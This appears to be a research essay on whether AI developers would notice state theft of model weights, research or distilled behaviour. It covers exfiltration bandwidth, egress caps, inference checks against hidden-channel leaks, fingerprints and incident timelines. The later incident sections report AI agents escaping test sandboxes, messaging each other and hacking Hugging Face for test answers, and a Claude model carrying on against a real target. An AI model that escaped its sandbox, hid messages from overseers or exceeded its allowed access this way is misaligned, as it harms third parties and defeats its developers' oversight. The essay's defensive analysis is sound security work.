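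The models were better at spotting exfiltration. GPT-5 found all seven thefts across the two sets of preprocessed logs, with three false alarms. The models did worst on lateral movement. On the public dataset, the best model found 7 of 19 cases and raised 30 false alarms. This is a serious weakness for catching spies, who may spend months moving between machines before they copy anything.

The tests were also easier than a real search. Every scenario assumed that an analyst already had an alert or some other pointer to the relevant logs. The longest scenario covered 36 minutes, and none included an intruder trying to fool the model. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

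Two other sources suggest that AI is better at investigating from a known piece of evidence than at finding the first one. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) gave AI agents 57 tables of logs and asked questions that each started from a known piece of evidence. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since updated) describes a 2026 benchmark in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and says that frontier models "fail badly" at it. The survey also covers a system that turns written reports about attacks into draft detection rules, with 92% precision and 98% recall. Such a system could help a company without the State Department's staff write its own rules, but only for methods that somebody has already described.

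Companies already sell many AI services for this kind of work, but Anand and colleagues found little published research on how well the models do it. None of these tests measured whether AI shortens a spy's stay in a real network, so for now the claim that it does rests mainly on vendors' statements.

### A patient thief who keeps the material private

If a state intruder copies files and uses them only in its own laboratories, the victim can't count on the stolen material turning up. The CIA learned that its hacking tools had been stolen only because WikiLeaks announced that it had them. An employee had copied them about a year earlier, in spring 2016, from a development network that did not monitor users' activity. Even after the announcement, the agency could say only that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data.

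The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) says that if the employee had stolen the data for a foreign state that did not publish it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It adds that the same was true of the vast majority of data on comparable CIA systems. The admission is believable because the agency wrote the report for internal use. Senator Wyden obtained the redacted excerpt only after it had served as evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

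The Soviet case suggests that even heavy use of stolen material can stay hidden. Directorate T's material went into radar, computers and machine tools, and American companies had few chances to take Soviet military equipment apart and look for their own designs.

A warning from another victim also becomes less likely, because a patient thief can limit the number of victims, as the SolarWinds intruders did, or break into only one company.

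An intelligence service or a defector can still expose a thief who does nothing the victim would notice. But the victim can't arrange for either, and a service that learns of the theft may keep quiet to protect its source, as the Allies did with Ultra.

That leaves internal alerts and deliberate searches. Both work less well against a patient intruder, but neither depends on what the thief does with the material afterwards. Both require the victim to have recorded the break-in or the copying, and Microsoft had no such record for its signing key. It found out anyway because a thief has to use a stolen key on the victim's systems to benefit from it, which creates new records there. A thief can use a stolen design or research paper without returning to those systems, so the theft need not create any later records for the victim to find.

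## What the theft of model weights or research would leave behind

A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of an AI developer's finished model, or algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge used to build models. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the developer's model and would not require a break-in.

| What the thief copies | Where it is | Evidence of the copying | Evidence of later use |
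| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Very large files on relatively few servers | Access records and a large transfer out of the network | A mark in the weights or a telltale answer, if the developer can get at the copy |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, messages and people's memories | Perhaps a file download, but nothing for a conversation | A rival's better model, which independent research could also explain |
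| Model behavior | The answers that the developer sells | Accounts, questions and answers in the developer's own logs | A rival's model that behaves in a similar way |

### How long a terabyte takes

Weights are unusually big for something so valuable. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. Developers of closed frontier models don't publish the sizes, so take a round number. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes

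8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

A thief willing to take a year needs only about 0.25 megabits per second, which is less than a video call usually uses.

Whether anyone would notice a theft depends on how much data normally leaves the network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, or about 278 megabits per second on average.

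| Time taken to copy 1 terabyte | Speed needed (megabits per second) | Compared with the text traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 hours | 1,000 | 3.6 times as much |
| 1 day | 93 | 33% |
| 1 week | 13 | 4.8% |
| 30 days | 3.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.09% |

Anyone monitoring only total outbound traffic would see the two-hour theft but miss the year-long one, which would be smaller than the normal difference between weekday and weekend traffic. The year-long theft should stand out to anyone monitoring the storage server itself, as it would with a firewall, because the server would be sending 2.7 gigabytes a day to an unfamiliar address. Copying inside the network is harder to recognize as theft, because a developer has to copy the weights to its own machines whenever it sets up new servers to run the model.

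All these times grow in proportion to the size of the model. For a model like GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes, which would take 8 hours to transfer instead of 2.2. Compression can shrink the transfer, so a developer shouldn't assume a thief has to move the full size of the files.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer can also cap how much data a group of servers may send out. Brown and colleagues consider this one of the simplest and most effective defenses, provided the cap is close to what legitimate users need.

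How much a cap helps depends on what the servers do. If the service in the table above had a cap 10% above its normal traffic, the spare capacity would be 0.3 terabytes a day, and a thief could take the terabyte in a little over three days. A research cluster that only needs to send out 1 gigabyte a day could be capped at that level, and the same theft would take 1,000 days even if the thief used the whole allowance.

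A cap on outgoing traffic protects the weights less well when the servers that answer customers also send voice and video. If each of the 100 million users also received an image and half an hour of speech a day, outgoing traffic would be about 3,000 terabytes a day, and a terabyte of weights would be 0.03% of it. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that send users the finished speech and images, so that the cap around the weights can stay near the volume of the text.

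A cap forces the thief to spread the copying over more days, find another copy of the weights behind a looser cap, or carry a disk out of the building. More days give the developer more chances to detect the theft, but this helps much only if the daily chance of detection is reasonably high. At the 0.1% daily chance that Brown and colleagues assumed, the developer would catch a one-day theft 0.1% of the time, a 200-day theft 18% of the time and a 1,000-day theft 63% of the time. They acknowledge that a busier thief may be easier to catch, but their model ignores this, so the real advantage of a slow theft is probably larger than these numbers suggest.

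### Checking the model's answers

Servers that answer customers have to send out a lot of data, so an intruder who controls one could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could detect this.

They distinguish thefts by speed. A very fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to notice and respond. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. They aim to leave the thief with a choice between getting caught and spending months or years on the copying.

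The method works because a model's answers are almost repeatable. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one partly at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so a second run with the same question and seed should produce nearly the same tokens. The developer logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server checks a random sample of the answers. The server flags any answer containing a token that the model was very unlikely to choose with that seed.

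The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In about 2% of positions, these differences left the next token undetermined. An intruder could hide information in the choice of token at those positions.

The researchers tested four open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from a public collection of real chats. They calculated, without staging a theft, the most information anyone could hide in tokens the checker would accept. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked channel could carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

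A calculated limit is better evidence than a failed attack, because it also covers hiding methods that nobody has thought of yet. But an intruder might find prompts that leave the model more freedom than ordinary chats do, and Rinberg and colleagues do not settle how much that would help the intruder.

The checking seems to take little computing, because reading a finished answer takes less than writing one and the developer can check only a sample. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of those. False alarms are harder to judge, because the paper gives their rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. For every million tokens that carry no stolen data, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce 100.

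The 200-fold figure also rests on several assumptions:

- The intruder controls the server that runs the model, but not the server that checks it or the logs.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the developer will check.
- Every message that leaves is an answer to a real question.
- The weights have no other way out, such as an employee's laptop or a stolen disk.

The first is the hardest to guarantee. An intruder who can take over the servers that run the model would presumably go after the checker next. Rinberg and colleagues call protecting the checker a core challenge and suggest keeping it almost entirely disconnected from other machines.

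The checker also flags ordinary software bugs. The researchers count this as an advantage, since it would give a developer a second reason to run the checker, but it also means engineers could blame a bug for any alarm, even one set off by a theft.

### Research that fits in a conversation

None of this protects algorithmic insights, because they are too small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that some of the most important ones have no "size defense". Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

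A one-page description of a technique takes up about 3,000 bytes, so a terabyte of weights is about 330 million times as large. Any cap on outgoing data that still lets researchers send email would also let that page out without delay. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, more than anyone can memorize, so stealing it probably requires copying files. But 50,000 lines at 40 characters each take up only 2 megabytes.

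Insights are also in many more places than weights. RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping weights only on servers, which rules out theft from a laptop. Confining insights in the same way would be extremely difficult, according to the later report, because researchers keep code on their own machines, discuss results in messages and remember what they have learned.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, including six they added for this kind of target. Among the six are drawing an employee into conversation, learning from a former employee, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, none of which leaves anything in a computer's logs. The 20 experts they consulted consistently ranked human spying as the most serious threat.

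Developers can still detect some thefts. The report recommends labeling and tracking sensitive documents, raising an alert when one leaves the network, and watching for employees whose behavior changes. For stronger protection, it suggests planting false details that would identify the source of a leak. These measures work mainly against someone who takes files, and the false details help only if they appear where the developer can see them.

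Later use of stolen research is weak evidence of theft too, because other researchers may have had the same idea or worked it out from the model's public behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who stole the method before publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, and outsiders would have taken the improvement for the result of good research. The thief would still have needed computing power, data and engineers to use the method, so this kind of theft suits a state with a serious AI industry.

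### Copying through customer accounts

With distillation, the developer's own machines handle every question and send every answer. If the developer keeps the logs, it has the evidence, and the difficulty is understanding it.

The developer can't detect the copying from volume alone, because ten million one-page answers take up only 30 gigabytes, or 1% of a day's traffic in the example of 100 million users. It has to look at who is asking and what they ask. One account that asks a huge number of varied questions is suspicious, but a company testing a new product might look much the same, and questions spread over many accounts are harder to connect.

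A thief who trains a model on another model's answers gets less than one who steals the weights. In the research that Brown and colleagues cite, models trained this way typically performed significantly worse than the original.

### Recognizing a stolen model

A developer that missed the theft of its weights might still recognize the model later if, for example, it had put a fingerprint in them. A fingerprint is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that does not noticeably affect the model's answers. Brown and colleagues tested one that records when and where a particular copy was made. They spread this record over one layer of a model in a tenth of a second, then trained the model further, as a thief might. Fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong afterwards, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole record.

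A fingerprint like this could also help a developer work out the scope of a theft. If each data center's copy carried a different record, the developer could tell from a stolen file which copy had leaked and roughly when, even if the logs had expired years before. But Brown and colleagues did not test the fingerprint against a thief who tries to remove it, and a developer needs the stolen file to read it.

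A developer can use a trigger phrase to test whether a model was stolen from it, even without that model's weights file. The developer trains its own model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase, then types the phrase into any suspicious model it can query. A normal reply doesn't rule out theft, because the thief may have trained the odd answer away.

Both methods fail if the thief never exposes the model. An intelligence service that runs the copy on a closed network offers nobody a file to inspect or a place to type a phrase. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has its weights, and that a state thief would expose the model in a recognizable form 10% of the time. After searching everywhere and finding nothing, the developer should lower its estimate only to

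0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

### Which attackers the defenses are meant to stop

Developers and researchers often describe security against theft using a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report. A system at each level can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
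| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders acting on their own | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND is more cautious about level 5, saying only that someone could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. It also estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a developer at level 3 should not expect to keep out a major intelligence service that has decided to target it. The levels measure what a developer can stop, but not how likely it is to notice an attacker who got in.

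Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights, where the higher levels are much more disruptive. Level 5 would mean banning remote work on the protected research, restricting travel and providing living quarters on site. They write that a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. A spy might then find the research easier to take.

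In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of level 4. The speaker said none of this was public, so outsiders can only guess where developers stand.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, that it will maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the numbers do not correspond to RAND's.) It expects these protections to meet a standard under which theft of the weights would not make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. That standard calls for precautions against "opportunistic theft". For models that could help create new biological or chemical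 weapons, or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's level 4. But it says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally, so it has not promised to stop a determined intelligence service.

In May 2025, Anthropic also changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from its ASL-3 security standard. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but still uses the ASL-3 protections as its baseline, so the exclusion probably still applies. Anthropic is being honest in excluding these people, who are very hard to stop, but the exclusion leaves a large gap. An employee working for a foreign service already has legitimate access, and much of what they copy will look like ordinary work.

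Anthropic's plans for noticing a theft are more ambitious. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans to monitor access to its weights and other valuable research, and to plant fake weights as decoys. The 2026 policy adds a goal, called "eyes on everything", to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Such logs could reveal a slow transfer of weights or an employee downloading unusual files, but they would not record what a researcher tells a friend at a conference.

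## Break-ins and leaks at AI developers, and who noticed

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer with legitimate access, copied confidential files for about a year. Google took about 18 months to notice. Outsiders have also got into OpenAI's systems at least twice, and several American developers accuse Chinese companies of training models on answers from the developers' own models.

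In the last two rows of this table, the intruders were the developers' own AI agents, so these incidents are not espionage. They are still a useful test of how quickly a developer notices trouble on its own machines.

| Case | What the intruder reached | Began | Who noticed | After how long | When outsiders heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linwei Ding at Google | Details of AI chips and data-center software | May 2022 | Google | About 18 months | March 2024 |
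| OpenAI's employee forum | Employees' discussions of their work | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | July 2024 |
| Distillation of Anthropic's Claude | Over 16 million exchanges | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown | February 2026 |
| Distillation of OpenAI's models | Hidden reasoning (success unknown) | July 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown, but stopped within 27 days | September 2026 |
| Hacktron's test of OpenAI | Employees' accounts and private code | July 25, 2026 | Hacktron reported itself | A few hours | September 18, 2026 |
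| Anthropic's models in outside systems | Three organizations | April 2026 | Anthropic, when it went back to check | About three months | July 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Production servers and private code | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days, then 9 | July 16, 2026 |

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

### Linwei Ding's notes

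According to the US indictment, Ding began copying text from Google's files in May 2022. He pasted it into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files. Software that looks for known confidential documents leaving the network may have missed the PDFs because each was a new file.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads.

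Google took about 18 months to detect Ding and roughly another four weeks to recognize how much he had taken. It had kept good records, whereas a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have found only the December uploads. But Google had a reason to search its records only because Ding carelessly promoted his start-up in public while he still worked there, which an employee spying for an intelligence service would have no need to do.

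In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that an intelligence service sent him.

### The 2023 forum break-in

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and gained access to internal secrets. According to GZERO Media's *Oh btw OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, OpenAI told its employees but not the public, which learned of the break-in from the New York Times in July 2024. The Times reported that executives had told the staff in April 2023, about 15 months earlier. It also reported that the hacker took details from employees' discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

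The hacker was a private individual. Some employees worried that if one person could get in, a state such as China could too, which seems right.

The case reveals less about detection. It is unclear how long the hacker had access, or whether OpenAI discovered the break-in itself.

### Did OpenAI notice Hacktron?

Hacktron is a small security company that looks for flaws in other companies' software. In July 2026 its researchers found a bug in Discourse, the service that hosts OpenAI's public help forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the researchers used a version of Claude for security professionals to write the attack. The forum server held login tokens that also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees whose accounts had access to the company's private code.

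Hacktron announced the break-in on September 18, but it took place on July 25. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) gives the times:

- Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, the researchers took control of the forum server.
- Between 08:00 and 10:00, they reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.
- Between 13:30 and 15:30, they got into employees' accounts and proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. They also messaged friends at the company.
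- At 22:49, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem.

There is no public sign that OpenAI noticed the break-in before Hacktron told it. But this was not a fair test, because OpenAI had the report several hours before anybody opened its code. The break-in also happened at 13:30 UTC on a Saturday, which is 6:30 a.m. in San Francisco. OpenAI might have noticed by Monday, since a proposed change containing an outside company's name is easy to spot.

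A spy would have read the code without proposing a change. The researchers read it through an employee's ChatGPT account, so their access probably looked much like the employee's normal work. OpenAI later found "limited reads" of information about the code and of changes to it in its records, but it reviewed those records after it knew what to look for.

The researchers stopped before studying the code they could have reached, so they can't be certain what it was. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the code collection, called Monorepo, holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights. Hacktron writes that until the flaw was fixed, an attacker could have taken over the account of anyone who logged in to the forum. OpenAI canceled the affected tokens, which stops further use but doesn't show whether anyone else had found the flaw first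 and used them.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to defense, and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues". He did not say whether the engineers had found flaws that nobody had used or had discovered an intruder.

### Distillation campaigns

In September 2026 OpenAI described a campaign of distillation (training one model on another's answers). According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the campaign began on July 1 at a low volume, surged on July 24 and 25, and ended by July 28. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, but was unsure whether all the users belonged to one group.

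The campaign targeted the models' hidden reasoning, which a model writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI gives the customer this text as an encrypted block that only OpenAI can read. The customer's software sends the block back with the next question, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The people behind the campaign didn't break the encryption. One of their methods was to paste a block from one conversation into another and ask the model there to reveal the contents.

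These attempts had to pass through OpenAI's own servers, just as Storm-0558's use of the stolen Microsoft key had to pass through Microsoft's. But users averaged only about four requests each, so checking accounts one at a time would have revealed very little. The early activity would have been especially hard to interpret, because academic researchers were testing a similar trick on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. OpenAI stopped the campaign quickly, within three or four days of the surge. It is unclear whether it had noticed anything in the three weeks before the surge.

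In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and could use the grades to train its own model.

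Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, so the company could watch what MiniMax was after, much as OPM watched its first intruder. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic did not say how long each campaign ran before it discovered them.

In September 2026 Anthropic added that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged between five and six requests a day, about as many as an ordinary person might make.

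Google has a similar complaint. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini model. The article treats the two companies' complaints about data theft as ironic.

The US government backed the developers in September 2026, when CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. If that is correct, the copying went on for more than a year before Anthropic's accusations, though developers may have noticed parts of it earlier without disclosing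 it.

The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Only the last would help much against 4,000 users who each make four requests. The agencies also suggest quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. This works only while the copiers don't know about it, so a developer that does this has a good reason not to announce what it has detected.

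Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, and Brockman said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. Moonshot made that denial before the September accusations, so it doesn't address them. A company could also make millions of requests to Claude without using the answers to build that particular model. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and much of their evidence consists of internet addresses and account records that outsiders can't check. Still, large-scale copying likely happened, because three developers and three agencies describe the same methods. The evidence that the Chinese government knew about it is thinner, and the agencies themselves say only that it likely knew.

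In all of these cases, the companies doing the copying got answers or pieces of reasoning, but not model weights. OpenAI says nobody gained direct access to stored conversations or broke into a database. Without the weights, the copiers had to keep querying the models, which gave the developers more chances to catch them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave them practice tasks on machines that were supposed to have no internet access, with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, able to take many actions in a row without a person's approval. Some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might have the answers to the tasks.

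The way out was through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software to the test machines. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of these dates.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, one team saw forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | An alert about scanning; staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
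| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in and closed it |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | Gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert about unusual account activity |
| July 20 | Lost the access that responders had found | Connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in |

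OpenAI's telemetry raised alerts three times. The June alert resembles cases where an organization accepts a less serious explanation. Staff correctly identified the source, a hacking test, but did not think it was serious enough to stop. In early July, OpenAI stopped one break-in but missed the system of messages that helped the agents find the next way out. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen the messages in May, but that the leaders of the July response did not know about them or understand their importance. Two groups each had part of the evidence, as in the example of the analysts on Monday and Thursday.

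Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which it detected with its own AI models (Michigan Public, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). It announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. The technical report dates this contact to July 17, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

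Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They called Hugging Face to have the credentials canceled and learned that it had already canceled two because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

The July 19 alert came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server name, which could have taken days or weeks longer.

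By then, the agents had been making forbidden internet connections for 11 days without an effective response. That is long enough to copy a terabyte at a steady 8 megabits per second. The agents wanted test answers rather than weights, and a terabyte should be much easier to notice than the files they moved, so OpenAI might still have noticed a theft of weights.

The account of how the hack was discovered comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside researchers, METR and Redwood Research, examined only the period from July 7 to 13, which leaves out the early warnings and the alert of July 19. CrowdStrike helped to check key findings. OpenAI's account is believable because it includes an embarrassing admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

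### Anthropic's models

Anthropic was slower to notice, although its models did less damage. It disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organizations during hacking tests, in incidents going back to April. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. thezvi points out in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic looked for such cases because of what had happened at OpenAI. Without those events, the incidents might have stayed unnoticed.

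*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organizations didn't notice either. Noticing was much harder for them than for Anthropic, which was running the tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. An unreleased model in another test came to the same conclusion and stopped. Anthropic could establish this afterwards from its own records, so the evidence had been there for a person or software to read.

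### Why an agent is not a spy

No foreign state was involved in these incidents, and nobody was trying to steal from the developers. The agents started on machines the developers had given them, so there was no initial break-in to detect. They also acted conspicuously, crashing a service, scanning the network and creating 22 administrator accounts, which a careful intelligence officer would avoid.

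For those reasons, OpenAI's nine-day delay could be a far too optimistic guide to how quickly it would notice a spy. It could also be too pessimistic, because OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards for the tests, and says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. Its staff also expected to see hacking, because hacking was the task, and they would not have that reason to expect it on an ordinary office network.

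On the research machines, however, the same confusion might have helped a spy, because analysts there could get used to blaming the tests for unusual activity. OpenAI could make this explanation easy to check by keeping a list of what each test is allowed to contact, so that any other contact stands out.

### Leaked weights

Model weights have leaked before, though not in any of the cases above. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and the French developer Mistral confirmed within days that it was an older Mistral model, which a customer's employee had leaked. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, and people learned of the leak because the leaker posted the weights publicly.

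## Would an AI developer know? The argument and its objections

Meta and Mistral found out about their leaks because somebody posted the weights in public. A foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do that. The argument that a developer might never learn of such a theft has five premises:

1. Capable states want the weights or the research.
2. Copying them removes nothing from the developer's machines.
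3. State intruders have gone unseen for months at well-defended victims.
4. AI developers do not detect intruders much better than those victims did.
5. A thief can use the material without revealing it.

If all five premises are true, the developer can't count on finding something missing, catching the intruder or recognizing its own work in somebody else's product. But it could still get a warning from outside, as the State Department did from the Dutch. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of copying American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, the administration planned to share intelligence about these campaigns with the companies. So the premises support only the claim that a developer might not know about a theft.

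### Is the material worth stealing?

Officials in Washington mostly accept the first premise. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes a 2025 US intelligence assessment that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Yusuf Mahmood testified before the House committee on China in April 2026 and described a state-backed campaign to steal American AI technology. China rejects such claims. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an embassy spokesman called the committee's findings about DeepSeek "groundless", though they concerned the use of American models rather than stolen weights.

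A better objection is that weights may not be worth stealing. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could hardly make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs. The weights also reveal little about how to build the next model, and lose much of their value if freely available models are only a few months behind. A state can also get part of the benefit through distillation, without breaking in.

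These are good reasons not to steal a model that is already on sale, but they are much weaker for an unreleased one, which no outside customer can query. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. A state that stole it could run it privately and speed up its own research.

The research itself may be even more attractive to a country that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. At that rate of halving, the American advantage is worth

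8 × log₂(5.3) ≈ 19 months of better methods.

The victim of a research theft would still have an advantage because it has more chips, but it would no longer have better methods than the thief.

### A few servers to watch

Nobody seriously disputes the second premise, but it rules out only one way of noticing a theft, since the copying can still show up in telemetry.

The third premise depends on what counts as "well-defended". OPM had weak defenses, so its 343-day delay in finding its second intruder is a poor guide to a modern AI developer. FireEye and Microsoft are better examples, and both missed state intruders for months. But their cases are famous because things went badly, and a company that removes an intruder on the first day has little reason to announce it. These cases therefore show that long stays can happen at well-defended companies, but not how often they do.

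Weights should also be easier to guard than the email and documents that most of these victims lost. They sit in relatively few places, they are huge, and a developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold them. I think this is the best objection to the argument as it applies to the theft of weights.

One reply is that weights stay in few places only if the developer makes sure of it. Researchers need copies of unfinished models for testing, and engineers put finished ones on many servers to answer customers. A thief will look for the copy with the weakest protection. A weaker reply is that Microsoft's signing key was also extremely valuable, and Microsoft still has no record of how it was stolen. The key was so small that no limit on traffic would have stopped the theft, so the case is more relevant to stolen research than to stolen weights.

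### Are AI developers better at noticing?

AI developers have a lot of money, good engineers and the newest AI models. An AI model can read far more logs than a team of analysts, and Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. These are advantages over OPM in 2014 or even FireEye in 2020.

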